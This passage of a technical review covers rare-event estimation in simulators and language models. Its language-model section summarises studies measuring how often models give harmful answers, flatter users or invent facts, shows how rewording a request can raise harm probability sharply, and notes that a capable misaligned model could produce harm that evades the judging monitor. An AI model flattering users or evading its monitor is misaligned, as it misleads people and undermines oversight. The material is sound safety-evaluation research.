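The diffusion model found a wider range of crashes than the cross-entropy method in every case. The cross-entropy method had to use a single normal distribution, which fits scattered failures poorly. But even the diffusion model missed more than half of the crashes with a vehicle from the west. Wang and colleagues could discover this only because ordinary simulation had already produced about a thousand crashes in each case, so nobody could make the same check for an event a thousand times rarer.

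The crash probabilities in the table come from crude Monte Carlo, since the diffusion model does not provide the density needed to compute importance weights for its samples. They also don't estimate crash rates in real traffic, because Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of crashes. The paper gives the noise a standard deviation of about 2.6 units of distance, while the car starts at most 0.65 units from the crossroads.

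*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalizing flow, which does provide a density. The flow is trained on ordinary simulation results and maps them to a standard normal distribution. The method then searches for a proposal in this simpler space, where separate failure modes are easier to reach. One test uses a simulated racing car that drifts around a corner with no other traffic, and training its flow took 500,000 simulation runs. The search draws from the flow instead of running the simulator, so the estimate depends on how well the flow reproduces rare outcomes, and its training data may include few or none of these.

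The 2022 study by Arief and colleagues uses a neural network to learn where the failures are. Their earlier method gave only an upper bound on the failure probability. They argue that such bounds are of little use for comparing two prototypes with similar safety, since the difference between the bounds may come from the method. In the new version, they treat the network's prediction as the failure region and place a normal distribution at each of its dominating points. This version needs 43 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo for a relative error of 10%, and over 600 times fewer when the system under test is a traffic-sign classifier, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate is not too low.

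### Checking a set of safe starting states

Engineers can also ask which starting states are safe for a vehicle. For an adaptive cruise control, they might use a simplified model to calculate a list of speeds and distances from which the car can always brake in time. Dietrich and colleagues test such a list with the importance sampling bound described earlier. Their list is calculated for a following car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the simulator the car brakes at only 3. At 30 metres per second, this lengthens the stopping distance from 56 to 150 metres.

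In 100 million ordinary runs, about 0.845% of the starting states on the list led to a crash. These states lay near the edge of the list, where the distance is barely enough for the speed. Most ordinary draws land elsewhere, so concentrating the draws near the edge made the upper bound approach the true value faster. An engineer could use this result to remove the unsafe states from the list or recalculate it assuming weaker brakes.

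The simulation treats both cars as idealised points, and Dietrich and colleagues did not compare it with real braking. They also drew the starting states uniformly from the list, so the 0.845% is the share of listed states that are unsafe. The crash rate on a real road would depend on how often drivers get into those states.

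## Can they measure how often a language model produces a rare harmful output?

An estimated crash rate for an automated vehicle depends on a simulated road and simulated drivers. A language model needs no stand-in of that kind, because it is itself a program, and a tester can run the same program that users will talk to. The model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the computer draws one of them at random. Given a prompt $c$, a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ therefore has the probability

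$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

Importance sampling suits language models because the tester can calculate the probability of a response exactly. If the proposal is a version of the model shifted to produce the harmful output more often, the weight of a response is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one. Splitting is also easy, because the probabilities for the rest of the response depend only on the prompt and the text so far.

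Two parts of the failure probability still have to be modeled. The base distribution includes the prompts, and nobody knows exactly what users will ask. The failure condition comes from a judge, usually another language model, that labels each response harmful or harmless. If $Q(c)$ is the probability that the response to prompt $c$ is harmful, the overall failure probability is the average of $Q(c)$ over the prompts.

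Most researchers have studied one source of randomness at a time. Some vary the prompt and make the response deterministic by always taking the most probable token. Others fix the prompt and sample many responses to it. These approaches can give very different probabilities. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 10% chance of a harmful response, and every other prompt has a chance of $10^{-9}$. The overall failure probability is then about $10^{-6}$, but a tester who measures $Q(c)$ perfectly for 1,000 random prompts will find only values of $10^{-9}$ 99 times out of 100.

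### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first version of the problem with three very small models of one, two and four layers. They defined eight prompt distributions that draw each token independently, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 targets for which this event had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, using 4.3 billion random prompts to get reference values. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

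The two importance sampling methods shift the prompts towards those that make the target output more likely. A competing method extrapolates from ordinary prompts. It records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) for each prompt and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, so 65,536 prompts can give 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate than this extrapolation, and both were more accurate than crude Monte Carlo.

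Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could be useful in future, because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, which is a number made by scrambling the prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

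In this comparison, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the error measure is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has such probabilities outside a benchmark. Their own error measure accepts zeros and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

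They also apply adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations. The method tracks the gap between the model's score for the target token and its highest score for any other token, and the event occurs when this gap reaches zero. Activations are continuous, so a Markov chain can move through them in small steps. This is harder with text, because changing one token can change the meaning completely.

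On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of the methods depended on the error measure. Splitting came closer to the reference values on average, although its errors varied more between targets. When Parulekar and Liu measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, splitting beat extrapolation at all three model sizes. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily than high ones, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer that bias, but it is an unintended result of the independence assumption and is not guaranteed to hold for another model.

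Splitting on activations uses its own base distribution, which Parulekar and Liu fit to activations from ordinary prompts. The rare event lies far in the tail of that distribution, where there is little or no data. In their tuning tests, a normal distribution typically gave about five times the error of one with heavier tails. Some activations the method reaches may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu therefore call the results diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

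The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest targets. A target with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

Both of these studies need access to the model's internals, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses. The researchers could therefore include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with ten open-weight ones. They draw a short list of numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed rule turns the list into a prompt using the vocabulary of a separate language model. They then run subset simulation on these numbers to reach more extreme responses.

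They measured two behaviours that waste computing power: very long answers and endless repetition. Some of their estimates use as few as 200 responses, so these are necessarily rough. If a run of that size has two levels with about 100 samples each, and a tenth of the samples pass each level, the relative error is at least 42%.

The larger difficulty is that the probability refers to prompts generated by the rule, whose tokens need not form a sentence that a person would type. The estimates also varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different vocabulary. They say their values are controlled reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

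### Many responses to one prompt

Safety tests often collect only one response to each harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The table shows the share of requests for which the judge classified at least one response as harmful.

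| Model | One response, always taking the top token | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 responses per request by using a shifted version of each model as the proposal. They choose the shift with a form of the cross-entropy method. They report that importance sampling matches crude Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. They also tested two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 innocent but leading prompts for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as crude Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer fault.

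The evidence is weakest for the rarest outputs, because each reference value comes from only 10,000 responses. For a reference value of $10^{-3}$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At $10^{-4}$, crude Monte Carlo produces one harmful response on average, so the relative error is 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out every request with a reference value of zero, which biases the remaining values upward. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, about one request in ten stays in the comparison, with a reference value at least ten times too high, so an accurate importance sampling estimate would look like an underestimate.

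Some of their estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 responses. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is $5 \times 10^{-12}$. This is poor evidence that the model is safe on that request, because the proposal may have missed a failure mode.

Small changes in wording matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with the most dangerous rewording, about 200,000 times higher. If the 26 wordings are equally common, the average probability is at least 0.7%, and that one rewording could account for nearly all of it. Using ordinary sampling, they confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates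 produced harmful responses after fewer samples.

### Events with known probabilities

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose simpler events so that they could check much smaller probabilities. Their main event is that a given word appears somewhere in the model's continuation of a prompt. Counting how often a rare word appears would take far too many continuations. But the model computes the word's probability at every step, whether or not it then produces the word. For a word $v$, each continuation therefore gives the estimate

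$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}$$

The expected value of each term is the probability that the word first appears at that position. A word can first appear at only one position, so the expected value of the sum is the probability that it appears at all. If a word has a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each of 50 steps, a single continuation gives an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. The same continuation can be used to estimate the probability of every other word in the vocabulary. For the rarest words tested, this method reduced the relative error of the reference values to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

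Yang and colleagues did not allow this shortcut in the methods they tested, which could use only whether the event happened. Their own method trains a shifted version of the model for each event and uses it as the proposal. They tested it on 319 events, with probabilities down to $10^{-9}$, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

The table gives some results for GPT-2 with continuations of ten tokens. The target was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. The first row is an average over ten events, and each of the other rows covers a single event.

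| Event | Probability | Crude Monte Carlo runs | Importance sampling runs | Saving in runs | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
| Three words in order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
| Three words in order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| Three words in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |

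Training the proposal for a single-word event takes 38,400 continuations and requires much more computation than the final estimate. This training reduces total computing time only for rare events. For the common three-word event in the second row, importance sampling with training took about 60 times as much computing time as crude Monte Carlo. For single words with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, importance sampling reduced computing time by a factor of more than 800 for continuations of 10, 30 and 50 tokens and for every accuracy target that Yang and colleagues plotted.

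A factor of ten is a loose accuracy target, and estimates from a small sample can miss it. With 128 continuations after training, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 was about 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than $10^{-7}$. For a true probability of $10^{-8}$, that means 19 out of 20 estimates fall between roughly $6 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred-million event from a one-in-a-million event, but not to show that a new version of a model is half as likely to produce the harmful output as the old one.

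Yang and colleagues report errors in orders of magnitude because the average squared error can make a useless method look good. If the true probability is $10^{-8}$, crude Monte Carlo with 128 runs has an average squared relative error of about 780,000, almost all of it from the rare cases in which the event occurs. A method that always returns zero has a squared relative error of 1, so it looks 780,000 times better. In one of their tests, the word with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement by this measure.

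The other methods they tried did much worse on rare words. Dorman and colleagues' 2026 Markov chain method worked for moderately common events but recorded none with a probability below about $10^{-5}$, even with more computing time. Cross-entropy searches over simpler shifts gave no measurable saving for continuations of 50 tokens.

These results are the best evidence so far that importance sampling can reach probabilities of $10^{-9}$ in a language model, but the events are much easier to target than harmful ones. Training can raise the probability of a word by using the probability that the model already assigns to it, but no such number is available for "deletes important data without permission". Yang and colleagues suggest training on something that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. They warn that if the training signal ignores some of the ways the event can happen,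 later steps in the method cannot recover them. Even with single words, the method needed about four times as many continuations on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 for the same accuracy.

### Splitting a response partway through

With a shifted model, each response's weight is a product over all its tokens, so the weights can degenerate in long responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposed a form of splitting that draws every token from the original model. The method pauses the responses at several checkpoints and uses the model's activations or a score for the text so far to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then redistributes the responses so that each group has about the same number but keeps its total weight.

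Suppose 1,000 partial responses each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look suspicious. The method copies these ten until there are 500, and reduces the other 990 to 500. The suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01, so each copy gets 0.00002. If five copies end in a harmful response, they contribute $5 \times 0.00002 = 10^{-4}$ to the estimate. The remaining ordinary responses each get a weight of 0.00198, so if one later turns harmful, it contributes 99 times as much as a harmful copy from the suspicious group.

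Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and that its variance falls when the responses in each group have similar chances of ending in the event. They report that the method is more efficient than crude Monte Carlo on several safety tasks, with small and large models. It needs no training, and the same responses still give an unbiased estimate if the tester later changes the definition of harm. A proposal trained for one definition may rarely produce the failures covered by another. But a poor grouping still leads to the apparent bias known from other splitting methods. If harmful responses begin like harmless ones, the method won't copy them more often, and most estimates will be too low.

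### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods estimate how often the judge says "harmful". Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true probability is $p$, the judge flags responses with probability

$$p_{\text{flagged}} = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For a rare harm, the second term can be much larger than the first. With $p = 10^{-6}$, $m = 10\%$ and $f = 10^{-5}$, the flagged probability is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, about eleven times the true value. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error. The missed responses lower the flagged probability by only about 1%.

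False alarms could also inflate the results for 10,000 responses per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The result for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge did better. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses was at most about 2 in 100,000, if the rate was the same for every request. The rate could still be higher for a model that phrases its refusals differently.

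Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem of judge errors and may worsen it, because the search favors whatever the judge flags. If false alarms are more common than real harm, the best-fitting proposal is one that produces false alarms. People can read the flagged responses and set the contributions of the harmless ones to zero. Harmful responses that the judge missed are harder to find because they are mixed in with all the other unflagged responses. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned model could produce harmful responses that escape detection.

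A judge model can at least make the event precise. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 ends its answer with yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The probability then depends on GPT-4 as much as on the model being tested.

Using a judge also rules out the shortcut that gave Yang and colleagues their reference values. The probability that the judge will call the response harmful is not known at any step of the response, so the tester has to generate complete responses and judge each one. For a harm with probability $10^{-8}$, a reference value with a 10% error would take $10^{10}$ judged responses. The tests with real harms therefore stop at about $10^{-4}$, and the tests that reach $10^{-9}$ use single words. Most of the models are small by current standards, and none of the tests with reliable reference values involve an assistant that works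 through a long task with tools. To test such an assistant, the tester would have to simulate the user or the computer system it acts on, and would lose the advantage of running the system exactly.

### From test prompts to real traffic

A developer with records of real conversations can use a better distribution of prompts. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation (2026) estimates how often undesired behaviour occurs in conversations like those in deployment, but loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure show only that the failure probability is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If each message counts as one trial, that bound allows 7,500 failures a day.

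Extrapolation is another way to get from a test to a larger number of prompts. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts for which $Q(c)$ is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If one prompt in 10,000 has a harmful-response probability above 10%, a deployment with 50,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30% for the estimate and the other 70% as the "deployment". The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts.

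If no test prompt exceeds $\tau$, the observed share gives $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero for any number of prompts. Jones and colleagues (2025), whose work Parulekar and Liu describe as complementary to their own, instead use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. This lets them extend the pattern among the most dangerous test prompts to a much larger deployment. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating $Q(c)$ by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful response instead. Importance sampling could give better estimates of $Q(c)$. But extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues, and a kind of prompt that is absent from the test set may not follow it.

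Even with a precise value of $Q(c)$ for each prompt, estimating the overall failure probability can take a very large number of responses. In the opening example, one prompt in 100,000 caused nearly all the harm. Drawing at least one such prompt with 95% probability takes about 300,000 random prompts, and 500 importance samples for each would require 150 million responses. Crude Monte Carlo, with one response per prompt, has a 95% chance of producing a harmful response after only three million. Even a perfect shifted model with one response per prompt would still need the 300,000 prompts, so it would reduce the number of responses at most tenfold. A larger reduction requires a proposal that also shifts the prompts, and the accuracy of its weights depends on how accurately we can model what people ask.

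## How wrong can the answer be when the simulator is wrong?

A tester who misjudges what people ask a language model gets the wrong failure probability even with a perfect sampling method. Mistakes about gusts, traffic or steel have the same effect. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the failure probability that the simulator and its base distribution imply, and $p_{\text{real}}$ the probability in the real world. The total error of an estimate $\hat p$ is then

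$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat p - p_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model-form error}}$$

More runs reduce only the sampling error. The usual confidence interval also covers only that error, because the interval depends only on the simulator's outputs. The model-form error can come from the base distribution or from the part of the simulation that turns inputs into an outcome, which Lam (2021) calls the system logic in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*. Corso and colleagues define failure probability for a fixed system and environment, and take the distribution of disturbances from experts or data.

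Suppose real gusts have a spread 10% larger than the analyst assumed. In the one-sided gust problem, 570 draws from the tilted proposal give $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with a standard error of $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$. The real failure probability is $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so the model-form error is about 85 times the standard error. A million draws would cut the standard error to $7 \times 10^{-10}$ but leave the total error almost unchanged.

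### Small errors in the inputs

The table shows how the probability of a gust above 5 changes with the assumed distribution. The last row uses a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails.

| Distribution of gusts | Probability of a gust above 5 | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| Normal, spread 1.01 | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.3 |
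| Normal, spread 1.1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10 |
| Normal, spread 1, mean 0.5 instead of 0 | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 12 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom, spread 1 | $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2,300 |

The t distribution is hard to tell from the normal distribution using ordinary gusts. It puts 4.9% of all gusts more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.6% for the normal.

The probability of a rarer event is more sensitive to the spread of the input. If the threshold is $c$ and the spread is $\sigma$, the failure probability is $P(Z > c/\sigma)$, where $Z$ is standard normal. To first order, increasing $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.01 raises this probability by about $c^2 + 1$ percent, which is 10% at a threshold of 3 and 26% at 5. At a threshold of 10, the first-order approximation is too low, and the probability nearly triples. The best sampling methods lose little or no accuracy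 as an event becomes rarer, but their answer becomes more sensitive to the input distribution.

Real data are also much harder to get than simulated draws. An analyst who estimates the spread from $n$ recorded gusts has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. To know the failure probability to within 10%, the analyst must know the spread to within 0.39%, which takes about 34,000 recorded gusts. Only 570 simulated gusts are needed for a sampling error of 10%. The 34,000 recorded gusts are enough only if the distribution is normal.

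*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries. Very few failed unusually early, so the estimated probability of an early failure depends mainly on which curve the analyst fits to the rest.

The effect of a missing tail also depends on how failures happen. Suppose a structure fails when the sum of 100 independent standard normal loads exceeds 50. This also has probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, but in a typical failure the loads average only about 0.5 above their means. Cutting off every load distribution at 3 lowers the failure probability only to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. With heavy-tailed loads, a single enormous load can cause the failure, and the data may contain no load close to that size. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*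 (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) concludes that simulating from the recorded data alone can work for light-tailed problems but is unreliable for heavy-tailed ones, even with a moderately large data set.

### The worst case near a given model

Instead of trying alternative distributions one at a time, we can ask how high the failure probability could be under any distribution close to the base distribution. Let closeness mean a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\delta$, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Suppose an alternative distribution $Q$ gives failure a probability of $y$, while the base distribution $P$ gives it $p$. The divergence then splits into three parts:

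$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \left[y\ln\frac{y}{p} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-p}\right] + y\,D_{\text{fail}} + (1-y)\,D_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $D_{\text{fail}}$ is the divergence between the two distributions among failing runs, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the divergence among safe runs. Neither can be negative, so the closest alternative with failure probability $y$ makes both zero by keeping the proportions within each group unchanged. The worst-case probability is the value of $y$ above $p$ at which the bracket equals $\delta$. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) solves the same equation to find the worst-case probability that a system stays in its current state.

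For small probabilities, the equation is approximately

$$y\left[\ln\frac{y}{p} - 1\right] \approx \delta$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the solution is $y \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-3}$. The worst-case model makes every failing run about 1,600 times as likely and every other run only 0.16% less likely.

| Divergence $\delta$ | Worst case for $p = 10^{-6}$ | Worst case for $p = 10^{-9}$ |
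|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 0.01 | $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.001 | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

A divergence of 0.01 is small. If the alternative distribution is true, a hundred real observations give a likelihood ratio of only about $e$, or 2.7, on average in its favor over the base distribution, which is weak evidence. Yet at this divergence, a redesign that lowers the simulated failure probability a thousandfold, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$, only halves the worst-case failure probability. To keep the worst case within a factor of $e$ of a simulated $10^{-6}$, the divergence must be no larger than $10^{-6}$.

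An engineer can also start with an acceptable worst-case probability and calculate how low the simulated probability must be. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports Hu and Hong's result that a limit on the worst-case probability is equivalent to a stricter limit on the simulated one. At $\delta = 0.01$, keeping the worst case below $10^{-3}$ requires a simulated probability of at most $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Keeping it below $10^{-4}$ requires about $10^{-48}$, and no engineer could defend the claim that a real machine fails that rarely.

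The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the whole discrepancy comes from extra failures. The normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 has a divergence of 0.0097 from the standard normal. The worst case at that divergence is about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly 500 times the failure probability under this distribution. For the t distribution, the divergence is 0.047 and the worst case is $5.3 \times 10^{-3}$, eight times the failure probability under that distribution.

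Birrell and colleagues get tighter bounds by limiting more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is only the average logarithm of the density ratio. If $\pi'$ is the alternative density, their bound implies for any $\alpha > 1$ that

$$P_{\pi'}(\text{failure}) \le p^{\,1-1/\alpha}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi'(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For the spread of 1.1 and $\alpha = 5$, the expectation is 1.71 and the bound is $6.5 \times 10^{-6}$, only 2.4 times the right answer. But for the t distribution the expectation is infinite for every $\alpha$ above 1, so any finite limit on the expectation excludes that distribution. The tighter bound depends on an assumption about how heavy the real tail can be, and the analyst lacks tail data.

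Another measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) proves that as a normal model's failure threshold $r$ rises, the worst-case failure probability within a fixed distance $d$ of the model falls no faster than about $d^2/r^2$. Moving a share $m$ of the probability from the centre to the threshold produces a squared distance of about $mr^2$, so a share of about $d^2/r^2$ can always be moved without exceeding $d$.

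In one example with two normal inputs and $d = 0.001$, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowers the ordinary failure probability about 130-fold, to $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$, but lowers the worst-case probability only 7.5-fold, to $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$. Importance sampling computes this worst case to within 0.04% from ten million draws. That figure covers only the sampling error of the bound, and the analyst still has to choose $d$.

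In the gust problem, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 is just enough to include the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1. The worst-case failure probability within that distance is $2.7 \times 10^{-3}$, about 1,000 times the failure probability under that normal distribution.

### When only the parameters are uncertain

An analyst who trusts the form of the model can use much less pessimistic methods. Suppose 50 recorded gusts have an observed spread of 1, and the analyst assumes that gusts are normally distributed with mean zero. Bayesian inference then gives a posterior distribution for the true spread, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. With a standard uninformative prior, 95% of the posterior lies between 0.84 and 1.24.

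**Nested simulation** draws a spread from the posterior in an outer loop and estimates the failure probability for that spread in an inner loop. Using 200 outer draws, with 570 inner draws for each, takes 114,000 inner draws in total. Apart from a little sampling error, 95% of the resulting probabilities lie between $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ and $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

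**Averaging over the posterior** reduces these probabilities to one number, $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. This is 13 times the value for a spread of 1, because large spreads raise the average far more than small spreads lower it. Averaging requires no inner loop, since each run can use a new spread and a new gust. The average is the right probability for a single encounter, but it can mislead about a fleet, because all its aircraft face the same unknown spread. Over a million encounters, the expected number of failures is 3.7 when averaged over the spreads, but for more than half of the plausible spreads the expected number is below 0.4.

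Reweighting stored runs avoids most of the computation. The analyst keeps the inputs and outcomes of the original importance sampling run and replaces the base density in each weight with the new one. For a spread of 1.1, the 570 stored draws give the new failure probability with a relative error of 9%. The method is less reliable for the t distribution, under which 11% of the failures involve gusts above 8. The stored draws contain fewer than one such gust on average, and the variance of the reweighted estimate is infinite.

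**Probability bounds** replace the posterior with a range. If the analyst knows only that the spread is between 0.9 and 1.1, the failure probability is between $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$. If the analyst knows only the mean and variance, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality gives an upper bound of $1/26$, or 3.8%. Separate ranges for several rare events can allow implausible combinations of probabilities. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) excludes some of these by also limiting the divergence between the rare-event probabilities and their estimates.

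Suppose that the real gusts follow the t distribution. The real failure probability is then $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$, more than 20 times the upper end of the nested simulation's range, because the analyst tried only normal distributions with different spreads. With 5,000 recorded gusts, the range would narrow around the wrong answer, running from about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$. But about seven of those gusts would be stronger than 5 in either direction, so an analyst who looked at the largest values would see that the normal distribution is wrong.

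### When something is missing

A simulator can also omit a cause of failure. If a sensor fault brings down one aircraft in a million encounters and the simulator has no such fault, the real failure probability is at least $10^{-6}$, however small the simulated one is. Redrawing the spread of the gusts or reweighting the stored outcomes does not correct this, because the simulated sensors always work.

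| Method | Wrong parameter | Wrong shape of distribution | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation, posterior average | Covered | Only if the analyst includes other shapes | Not covered |
| Reweighting | Covered | Covered if the stored runs reach the new tail | Not covered |
| Probability bounds | Covered | Covered if the bounds allow any shape | Needs a separate bound for the mechanism |
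| Divergence limit | Covered within the limit | Covered within the limit | Not covered if the base distribution rules it out |
| Wasserstein limit | Covered within the limit | Covered within the limit | Only if it acts like a change in the inputs |
| Discrepancy term | Partly | Not covered | Covered if real data show its effect |

Worst-case methods that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence cover only distributions that give zero probability to every outcome the reference distribution rules out (*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties*, 2020). If the reference distribution gives sensor faults zero probability, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault makes the divergence infinite. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the divergence only between distributions over two outcomes, failure and no failure. But then knowing that $\delta$ is small enough amounts to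 already knowing the real failure probability fairly well.

A discrepancy term represents the simulator's errors explicitly. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan model a real measurement $z$ under conditions $x$ as

$$z(x) = \rho\,\eta(x, \theta) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, $\rho$ is a scaling factor, $b(x)$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. They model the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, the kind of flexible curve used in Kriging, and learn the discrepancy and the parameters together from real measurements.

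The earlier beam's margin has a mean of 200 kN and a standard deviation of 50 kN. If load tests show that the calculated margin is right on average but typically off by 20 kN, the total standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{50^2 + 20^2} = 54$ kN, and the failure probability rises from $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$. If the tests also show that real margins are 10 kN lower on average, it rises to $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The engineer does not need to know what causes the difference, so this method can correct for an unknown flaw in the system logic, which no other method in the table can do.

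The correction has two weaknesses. A lower margin in the tests could come from weaker steel or from a flaw in the model, and the engineer often cannot tell which from the data. This matters when the engineer uses the result for another design, which may have the same steel but not the same model flaw. The tests are also mostly done under ordinary conditions, so the engineer has to extrapolate the discrepancy near failure. If one beam in a thousand has a serious construction error, there is a 95% chance that none of 50 tested beams has one, in which case the discrepancy term will not reflect such errors.

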